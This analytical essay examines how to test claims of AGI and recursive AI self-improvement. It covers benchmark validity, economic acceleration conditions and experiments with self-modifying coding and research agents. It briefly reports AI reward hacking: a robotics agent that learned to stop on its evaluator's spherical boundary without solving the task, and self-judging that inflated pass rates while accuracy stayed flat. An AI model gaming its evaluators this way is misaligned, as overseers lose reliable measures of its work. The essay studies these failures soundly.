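Sühr and colleagues point out that designers who validate a new intelligence benchmark by comparing it with older ones are assuming that the older ones measure intelligence. The older benchmarks might all instead measure something like the computing power used in training. In that case, a strong correlation would be evidence that the new benchmark doesn't measure intelligence either.

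### Whether a pass predicts anything outside the test

Psychologists have never had an independent record of human intelligence either. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate a test when no agreed outside standard exists. The test's designers state a network of predictions that follow from their theory, including some that would probably fail if the theory were wrong, and then check them. Human intelligence tests do fairly well by this standard, because their scores predict educational attainment, job performance and health.

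IEEE Spectrum cautions against assuming that these predictions carry over to AI. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked this for tests of sexism, racism and morality. Across 17 models, scores did not match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some correlations were negative. Tests of ability might be more predictive than tests of attitudes, but the time horizons that analysts inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index were far longer than those in data on work inside AI companies.

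A threshold depends on a model's absolute score, which benchmarks often measure badly. In 2019 Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, by closely following the original procedure. The ranking of models barely changed, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A model that scored 76 percent on the original test set could have passed a 70 percent threshold there and failed it on the new one. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models trained on the same data, but argue that this doesn't justify comparing models with people.

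Researchers could test the predictions of an AGI threshold directly by comparing a system just above the pass mark with one just below it, of similar age and cost. Twenty organisations that had no part in designing the test would try both systems on their own work and judge the results without knowing which system produced them. If the threshold had no predictive value, each organisation would be equally likely to prefer either system, and there would be about a 2 percent chance that at least 15 would prefer the one above the mark. If the system above the mark won only on work that resembled the test, the threshold would be measuring a narrower skill. If it also won on very different work, that would be good evidence of generality.

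### Why a published threshold weakens

In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm for true AGI. After Astra scored 99.9 percent in September, Greg Brockman called the benchmark "saturated", meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish better models. But ARC Prize pointed out that it had said at the test's launch that saturation would not be "proof of achieving AGI".

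Passing a test can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient, so asking for more evidence after a pass doesn't necessarily change the standard. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that can't learn simple games doesn't meet that definition, but learning them meets only part of it, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much real work has neither. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar point in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, saying that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

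A pass also becomes weaker evidence once developers can train for the test, because a system that isn't general becomes more likely to pass. For example, someone might think a system has a 10 percent chance of being an AGI and expect an AGI to pass 95 percent of the time. If other systems pass only 5 percent of the time, a pass should raise that 10 percent to about 68 percent. If training for the test lets other systems pass half the time, a pass should raise it to only about 17 percent.

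Someone who believes that Astra is an AGI could reasonably object that critics will dismiss any test as soon as a system passes it. One answer is to choose the tasks after the developers finish training the system. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge can design any experience and doesn't reveal it in advance to the AI or to the human it is compared with. This makes it much harder to prepare for the specific tasks. But the verdict then depends on the judge's choices, so the test would need many judges who agree beforehand on what counts as success.

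### Keeping, dropping or narrowing the idea of AGI

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They argued that a general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every field or work like a human mind, and that no person meets the first two conditions. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and the four researchers see no reason to demand a different kind of evidence from machines.

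Chen and colleagues' argument is a strong reply to critics who reject a system because of one strange mistake. But people's words and actions are such good evidence of intelligence partly because we know which human abilities go together. For example, a person who can explain a contract will almost certainly remember tomorrow that they read it. We can make the same inference about a model only if its abilities are connected in the same way, and the work on measurement invariance gives little reason to assume that they are. Chen and colleagues may be right that models meet a modest standard, such as competence at a wide range of tasks, but the evidence is much weaker that they meet one that also requires human-like reliability or learning.

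Other researchers want to stop using AGI as a goal or a measure. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued in 2025 that treating AGI as the field's main goal creates an illusion of consensus, and that researchers should state more specific goals. Krakauer suggests talking about the dimensions of intelligence, so that people, animals and machines could each be strong in different ones. As with DeepMind's cognitive profiles, researchers would not have to combine the dimensions into one score.

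Morris and colleagues defend the concept of general intelligence because it is tied to researchers' goals, to predictions about AI's effects and to some of its risks. If researchers dropped the concept and only listed specific abilities, people could infer little about whether a system could learn a job that isn't on the list, which is the main thing many of them want to know when they ask whether it is general.

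A third approach keeps the tests but validates them only for a stated purpose. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional bodies, tre ​at validity as support for a particular interpretation and use of a score. On this view, nobody can validate an AGI test in the abstract. But without settling what intelligence is, an employer could check whether systems that score above a certain mark handle its customers' complaints well enough to work without supervision.

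In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues proposed instead that a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Sühr and colleagues use this definition, which would require AGI testers to show that machines have a general intelligence and that it produces their test results. Experiments could help, because researchers can change a model's training or inputs and see which scores change, which they can't do with a person. The employer would only need evidence that the pass mark predicts good work, but it would need new evidence before using the same mark to decide whether a system should manage its accounts.

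## Stating a claim of recursive self-improvement so that it can be tested

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in the 2000s, building on Good's argument about machines that design better machines. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) surveyed 28 publications and found that most of the field's terms were coined once and never reused. RSI is one of the few that caught on, but just as people mean different things by "AGI", they use "RSI" for at least three different claims.

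### Three claims with one name

Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who both work at METR, sorted current uses of the term in a short research note:

- Any feedback from AI to AI development counts. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy use the term this way.
- Only full automation counts. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said in June that "we are not there yet".
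- Only feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential counts, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. The researcher Nathan Lambert uses this definition.

The first claim is true but not very informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls this kind of feedback "weak recursion" and points out that it is normal in the history of technology. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. The essay's "strong recursion", in which a technology plans and develops its successor, has no known precedent.

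Full automation and acceleration can each occur without the other. If AI systems replaced all 1,000 researchers at a company and did the same work at the same speed, the company would have automated its research without making progress any faster. At another company, people might still choose every project while each new model makes them productive enough that the next one arrives sooner. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses "RSI" for both cases. He calls the first "maximalist" and the second, a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI laboratories, "prosaic".

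Good's argument is missing a premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the proportionality thesis in 2010. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Even with this premise, the argument may fail, because the design problems may get harder as the designers improve.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, therefore set the term aside and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They distinguish this from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities would go to infinity in finite time. It also differs from the point at which AI could do research as well as people at the same cost, since a company might still keep its human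 researchers after that point.

### When progress speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when engineers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. By one measure it rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Let $\dot{A}$ be the amount by which $A$ increases per year, and $L$ the amount of research labour. A simple version of the model is

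$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi}$$

The exponent $\varphi$ is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency. If $\varphi$ is 0.5, a 1 percent rise in $A$ raises $\dot{A}$ by about 0.5 percent. Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{\varphi - 1}$$

With labour held fixed, there are three possibilities:

- If $\varphi$ is below 1, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. With $\varphi = 0.5$, a growth rate of 40 percent a year drops to about 28 percent by the time $A$ has doubled.
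- If $\varphi$ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If $\varphi$ is above 1, the growth rate rises. With $\varphi = 1.1$, it goes from 40 to about 43 percent when $A$ doubles.

Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. Those industries kept growing steadily only because they put more and more people and money into research.

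AI adds a second route from $A$ to $\dot{A}$. More efficient training produces a more capable model, and that model helps researchers find further improvements. If a 1 percent rise in $A$ raises capability $C$ by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ percent, and each 1 percent rise in $C$ raises $\dot{A}$ by $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$ percent, the effect of going round this loop is the product of the two elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues call it the core feedback loop. Adding the direct effect from the Jones model, which they write as $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}$, gives their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

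$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Suppose the direct effect is 0.5, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$ is 0.8. The total is $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$, so progress slows down unless the company keeps adding people or chips. If models become more useful to researchers and $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$ rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1 and progress speeds up even without more people or chips. The elasticities in a loop multiply, so the loop adds almost nothing if any one of them is close to zero. This could happen, for example, if a model had brilliant ideas but nobody had the chips to test them.

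If the elasticities always added up to 1.1, a company whose efficiency was tripling every year would reach infinite efficiency after about nine years. This is impossible, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point. The claim that progress is accelerating by itself now is therefore much weaker than the claim that it will continue to.

### The 15 percent threshold

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, experiments and AI research work into a single quantity, research effort $R$. They assume that effort affects progress in the same way whether people or machines supply it. The condition then becomes

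$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the return to research. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so the return is about 1.

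They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. They set $C$ equal to $e^{\text{ECI}}$, so each additional ECI point multiplies $C$ by $e$. From data on models and their training compute, they estimate that $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points.

If companies stopped adding people and chips, AI alone would have to triple research effort each year. Seven ECI points would therefore have to triple research effort, a rate of $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent, per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so on this estimate Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

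The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic engineers later reported getting four times as much done with AI as they would have without it. Over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point, because $1.09^{16}$ is roughly 4. An average of 15 percent per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold.

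Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was probably not sustaining its own acceleration over this period. They consider the 9 percent very likely an overestimate, because it rests on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Those engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. In addition, an uplift to people's work does not speed up research by the same amount, because research also needs chips for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and experimental computing matter about equally. In that model, a fourfold uplift to labour only doubles research effort, and the 9 percent falls to about 4 percent.

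But the threshold is just as uncertain. Published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold. With tenfold growth, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. If research effort had instead been growing ninefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 31 percent. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

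The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. In METR's November report, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated a productivity gain of about 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort also doubled, the gain per point would meet the 15 percent threshold only if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. Anthropic's models were gaining about 4.5 points every eight weeks on the company's own version of the index, so the gain per point may still have been below the threshold.

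### Bottlenecks and narrow progress

The elasticities can also fall because part of the work doesn't speed up. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step 10 times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total only to 50.5, and no further improvement can take it below 50. Progress can therefore satisfy the condition for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

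AI agents may already run into limits of this kind. When METR had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Money spent on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. Shortages of data, human judgement or computing power for experiments could also weaken the self-improvement loop.

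Even a lasting acceleration might be confined to narrow capabilities, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the ones that help improve algorithms. A program can check within minutes whether new code trains a model faster, so AI could get better at writing such code, use it to build a better model, and repeat. Its advice to a manager might hardly improve, because good feedback on advice can take months. The condition for acceleration includes only narrow capabilities. Broad ones will accelerate too only if efficiency gains keep improving them. If the loops add up to 1.2 but the elasticity of broad capabilities falls by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent rise in efficiency, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9 and their growth slows.

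METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but Hyperdimensional notes that this finding applied to "well-specified tasks". According to the essay, people at the company probably did much of the specifying, and the report contains almost no evidence of strong recursion.

Anyone making a claim must also specify which inputs count as coming from outside. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues exclude this loop from their basic condition by holding computing fixed. Their extended condition includes it, but requires estimates of five more elasticities. A company could therefore fail the basic condition and meet the extended one.

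### The data that would settle it

Most of these numbers are uncertain because AI companies don't publish what researchers would need to estimate them. Cunningham and colleagues ask for:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, to estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing;
- the shares of research spending that go to people, to experiments, and to running AI models that help with research, and how fast each is growing;
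- randomised trials of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model;
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how AI does on real problems in training language models;
- managers' estimates of how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

If managers expected little from doubling researchers or computing power alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest that the two depend heavily on each other. AI that did the work of extra researchers would then soon run short of computing power.

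The spending shares can also give a rough check on the 15 percent threshold. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input should match that input's elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues show that the gain in research effort per ECI point should then equal the share spent on running AI for research, multiplied by a factor estimated in older studies at between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low, though OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

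In the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much research AI companies have automated or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Companies have a commercial reason to keep some of this secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

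### Burtsev's reproduction number

Epidemiologists use a reproduction number to tell whether an outbreak will grow. If each infected person infects more than one other, it does. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to gains in AI capability:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

- $a$ is the recursive gain, the proportional increase in research productivity that one more unit of AI capability could bring.
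- $\chi$ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system.
- $\sigma$ is the rate at which research gets harder, measured as the proportional fall in productivity for each unit of progress.

Suppose one more unit of capability could raise research productivity by 10 percent, but only 60 percent of that gain reaches the next system, so the realised gain is 6 percent. If the same unit of progress makes further research 8 percent less productive, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is 6/8, or 0.75, and the effect of any extra gain fades over successive rounds. If better testing raised the share that reaches the next system to 90 percent, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ would be 9/8, or about 1.13, and the effect would grow.

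In this example the company crosses the boundary by improving its testing, with no change in the AI's ability, so crossing it need not coincide with reaching AGI. A company with a fairly limited model and an excellent development process could cross it first. Another company could build an AGI and stay below 1 because safety reviews or a shortage of chips delayed the use of most of the AGI's discoveries.

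Fast progress alone doesn't show that a company has crossed the boundary. Doubling its staff and chips may double its speed, but in Burtsev's basic model this also doubles the rate at which it uses up the easier improvements, so $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ stays at 0.75. Cotra similarly argues that a faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner, so if computing and staff grow only at their old rates, the uplift from AI has to keep increasing to maintain that pace.

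Recursive self-improvement doesn't require fast progress either. If $\mathcal{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is 1.05 and an improvement takes six months to produce a better research tool, the effect of an extra gain can grow by no more than about 10 percent a year, so it would take at least seven years to double. During that time, the company's benchmark scores might look much like those of a company below the boundary.

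A company's reproduction number can also fall back below 1. In one version of Burtsev's model, research gets twice as hard each time progress covers half the remaining distance to the limit of current methods. With a constant realised gain, a reproduction number of 3 would fall to 1.5 and then to 0.75. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and start another episode.

Burtsev also shows that a group of companies can cross the boundary together even if none crosses it alone. For example, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each might gain another 0.4 from the other's published research, tools and former employees. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which a test of either company alone would miss.

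In Burtsev's simulations, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years with no recursive feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback. In a scenario with weaker feedback, the reproduction number rises above 1 and falls back below it well before AGI arrives. These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different patterns, and nobody has measured the actual strength directly.

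### How many rounds it takes to tell

Gains over successive rounds of self-improvement are hard to measure. Suppose two AI systems each gain 10 points in the first round. After that, the first system's gains shrink by 10 percent each round, and the second's grow by 10 percent.

| Round | Shrinking: gain | Shrinking: total | Growing: gain | Growing: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
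| 2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 27.1 | 12.1 | 33.1 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 34.4 | 13.3 | 46.4 |

The first system could improve forever without gaining more than 100 points in total, while the second has no limit. Yet after two rounds their totals differ by only 2 points. If each measurement has a typical error of 2 points, nobody could reliably tell them apart.

After four rounds the totals differ by 12 points, but this comparison relies on knowing that both systems gained exactly 10 points in the first round. A tester with only one system would have to estimate the first gain too. The natural check is to subtract the gain over the first two rounds from the gain over the last two. For the growing system, the difference is 4.4 points with a standard error of 4.9, so it could easily be due to chance. With six rounds, the gain over the last three exceeds the gain over the first three by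 about 11 points, more than twice the standard error. Six rounds would take three years at one model generation every six months.

A self-modifying program may complete six rounds in a day, so this problem is much less serious for such programs than for companies.

### More each round, but on which scale?

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress is speeding up can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose the growing system started at 50 points, so its scores are 50, 60, 71, 83.1 and 96.4. Its gains in points rise each time, but its percentage gains are 20, 18.3, 17.0 and 16.0, so its progress is slowing on a logarithmic scale. If it had started at 100 points with the same point gains, every gain would have been exactly 10 percent, and its progress would have been steady on that scale.

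A claim of growing gains can sound stronger than it is. In the Jones model, with an elasticity of 0.5 and constant labour, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to the square of time, for example from 100 to 121, then 144, then 169. Each gain is larger than the last, but the growth rate falls from 21 to 19 to 17 percent, so the process is fizzling out by Cunningham and colleagues' definition.

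Their condition partly avoids the problem. Stretching the capability scale would raise one elasticity in the core loop and lower the other by the same factor, leaving the product of the two unchanged. The 15 percent figure would change because it refers to one ECI point, but the verdict would not. Whether capability itself is accelerating still depends on how it is measured.

Testing published scores for acceleration also requires choosing which curves to fit, which data to include and which scale to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted eight growth curves, including a straight line, to each series of scores. It selected the data in four different ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. A straight line means that time horizons grow by a fixed number of hours each year if the chart shows hours, but that they have a fixed doubling time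 if it shows their logarithm.

A company could put its claim in a form that others can test: "With staff and computing held at this year's level, each of our next six models will raise algorithmic efficiency by a larger percentage than the one before, measured on a set of tasks fixed today." The claim would be refuted if any model's percentage gain were smaller than the previous model's by clearly more than the measurement error. No leading company is likely to stop buying chips for three years to run this experiment, so researchers have to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if one had.

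## Testing systems that rewrite themselves, iteration by iteration

Researchers can study small self-modifying programs without the long wait between model generations. They can also hold a program's computing budget fixed and restart it from the same point. These programs are therefore the best place to look for direct evidence that AI systems get better at improving themselves.

### How AI can improve AI

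Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, distinguish three mechanisms and compare each with a way in which human abilities have grown:

- Code and design, which they compare with genetic evolution. An AI system writes better training algorithms, model architectures or chip designs for its successors.
- Data, which they compare with culture. An AI system produces proofs, tools or notes that later systems look up or train on. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games against itself, while its design stayed the same.
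- Groups of agents, which they compare with the division of labour. Agents specialise and work more efficiently, and the savings pay for a larger group that can specialise further. Today's groups often gain more from working in parallel than from specialising, so it is unclear how much this will matter.

All three need a way to tell better versions from worse ones that keeps working as the system improves. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and think it could make self-improvement stall. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a robotics system that kept a change only after it had passed several tests. The system never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. Its evaluator used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on the surface.

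### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with coding tests.

The program they let the machine modify is a coding agent: Python code around a language model, including its prompts, tools and workflow. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays fixed, and so do the tests and the rules for choosing which agent to modify next. Each round has five steps:

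1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents with few working offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest children go on to a total of 200.
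5. A child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, had scored below their parents, so a search that kept only the best agent so far would have discarded them.

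Luck in picking the best agent can't explain the whole 30-point rise. If all 80 variants had been only as good as the first agent, the luckiest would typically have scored about 13 points above its true level on 60 tasks. Luck probably did inflate the results somewhat, because on Polyglot, a second coding benchmark, the score rose by 24 points on the tasks used for selection but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Extra computing may also explain part of the rise, since one of the new features was to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best answer.

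Zhang and colleagues also tested two versions of the machine, each with one component removed. In the first, the original agent made every modification, so the agent making the changes never improved. The modified agents improved early, but their gains then tapered off. The second version had no archive, and each agent built on the latest working one, so a bad change made later progress harder. The full machine beat both versions on both benchmarks.

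The first comparison is good evidence that letting the improver change helps over a whole run. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the later agents were better improvers, assuming that an agent that codes better is better at modifying itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a coding task, but an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a successor system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore selects agents by their descendants' performance.

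### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves programs. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator. Language models propose changes, the evaluator scores them, and the best correct programs are kept for further changes.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made the routine 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the routine took up about 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

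This is a case of an AI system speeding up the training of its own underlying models. But a 1 percent saving doesn't show that the next Gemini will be better at finding such savings. To test that, Google could give AlphaEvolve the same unimproved routines twice, once with the older Gemini and once with the newer one, on the same computing budget. If the newer model did better, the faster routine would probably explain very little of its advantage, but Google would still have to work out how much.

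### Separating recursion from search

A program that tries many changes and keeps the best ones is searching. For recursion, the part that proposes the changes, which Chen and colleagues call the improver, has to get better too. Let $g(s, I)$ be the average gain when improver $I$ works on starting system $s$ with a fixed budget. A later improver is better at $s$ if

$$g(s, I_{\text{later}}) > g(s, I_{\text{earlier}})$$

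An ordinary run can't show whether a later improver is better than an earlier one, because the system being improved changes too. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver can add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If researchers see an early improver work on A and a later one on B, the later one seems eight times as good, even though the two are equally good. A swap test avoids this problem by starting both improvers from identical copies of the same system.

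A convincing experiment must also give both improvers equal computing power. Giving each one 50 attempts is not enough if one uses ten times as much text per attempt. A separate run with a frozen improver shows whether changing the improver is worth the effort over many rounds. The final tasks must be new to the system, and the grader should not share the errors of the judge used during development. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues cite, a model's own judge passed 72 percent of its answers at first and 94 percent later, while true accuracy stayed at 20 percent.

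Researchers also have to repeat the whole process several times and allow for having picked the best of many variants. Suppose that none of $N$ proposed changes helps, but the test scores are noisy and the program accepts any change that beats the current best. The expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}$$

On average, 99 proposals would produce 4.2 apparent improvements. If errors are normally distributed, the final score would be too high by about 2.5 times the typical error. Retesting the chosen version on new tasks removes this bias.

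*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing each improver on several starting systems, because a revised improver may work only with the system it developed alongside.

### AIDE² and its ignition test

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies self-modification to an agent that does AI research, such as training models and designing algorithms. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-day run with 99 proposed rewrites. Every candidate had the same budget in dollars for each task, so a higher grade could not come from spending more. The program accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

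The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. The main run had seven and two further runs had two and four, for an average of 4.3, almost exactly what noise alone would produce. The timing in the main run is more encouraging, because five of the seven came at step 25 or later, where noise would produce only about 1.4. The best evidence of a real gain is that the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks that were not used in selection.

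But the engineers' agent proposed every rewrite in that run. Each accepted version became the code to edit next but never proposed edits itself, so the main run shows a successful search with a fixed improver. Srikanth and colleagues tested recursion separately in what they call an ignition test. They had the agent from step 47 improve a copy of itself for 50 steps, and had the engineers' agent improve an identical copy, also for 50 steps. After three runs each, the average grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The self-improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but Srikanth and colleagues rightly call the result inconclusive, because three runs are too few.

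Both averages are also very close to the 0.778 the main run reached. Progress may have been levelling off near the highest score this kind of rewriting could achieve on those tasks with the fixed model, Gemini 3 Flash.

### Two positive swap tests

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the Darwin Gödel Machine with a separate improver that can rewrite itself. They first let the system evolve on two tasks: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and designing rewards for training a robot. Then they moved the evolved improver to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

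The original and evolved improvers each had 50 rounds to improve the same simple grading agent. Over five runs, the median gain was zero with the original improver and 0.620 with the evolved one, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human graders. Chen and colleagues had rejected an earlier version of this experiment as a swap test because it moved the improver and the task-solving agent together. The new version moves them separately, and moving the task-solving agent alone gave a gain of just 0.100.

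This is strong evidence that the improver got better. But the simple agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came just from fixing the format. When the improvers could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, the system with the evolved improver reached 0.640 and the one that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improver gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the system's final score.

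*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaRSI, a system that can change a model's training data, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the software around it. It works in long rounds called terms. After each term, a higher-level agent revises the policy for choosing the next changes. MetaRSI raised the average score on four benchmarks by 10.9 points, compared with 7.3 points for a version with the same budget whose policy did not learn between terms.

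In MetaRSI's swap test, as Chen and colleagues summarise it, the original and revised improvers each worked on a copy of the same system. The revised improver added 7.2 points and the original 4.9. This is the most complete positive result of the three, but the recursion stops at the higher-level agent, which never changes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes also testing whether the updated improver's next revision of itself is better than one it would have made with its earlier knowledge.

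| System | Later improver better from the same start? | Frozen-improver control | Equal computing | Unseen tasks | Several runs | Allowance for picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | not tested | yes, did worse | cost per task could rise | partly | main result from one run | partly |
| AlphaEvolve's Gemini result | not tested | no | not reported | gain measured in real training | one reported result | gain measured in real training |
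| AIDE² | inconclusive | yes, the engineers' agent | same budget per task | for the final agent, not the ignition test | three per improver | for the final agent, not the ignition test |
| Hyperagents | yes | yes, did worse | same number of rounds | yes | five | yes |
| MetaRSI | yes | yes, did worse | yes | yes | five | yes |

None of the five shows that the improver's advantage itself keeps growing. Showing that would require a series of swap tests. In other systems, gains have shrunk quickly. ECG-RSI, which works on heart recordings, gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in its second and 0.38 in its third.

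Most published studies would do worse in this table. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claim a better improver, only four ran a swap test with equal budgets. Only 22 percent of all 90 repeated the full process at least twice and evaluated the results independently. An AI assistant did much of the coding of the studies and made many errors, but the share was lower still, at 14 percent, in a random sample that people checked.

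### From small programs to whole models

In most of these systems the underlying model is fixed, so the program can only get more out of abilities the model already has. The value of a better improver also depends on the model. STOP, an earlier system that rewrites its own improver, did better with the rewritten version on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. In *SelfSearch* (2026), freezing the improver lowered success on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.7 percentage points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model. Whether acceleration becomes self-sustaining depends on how much each better model speeds up the development of the next. Tests of a program that edits its own prompts and tools do not measure this.

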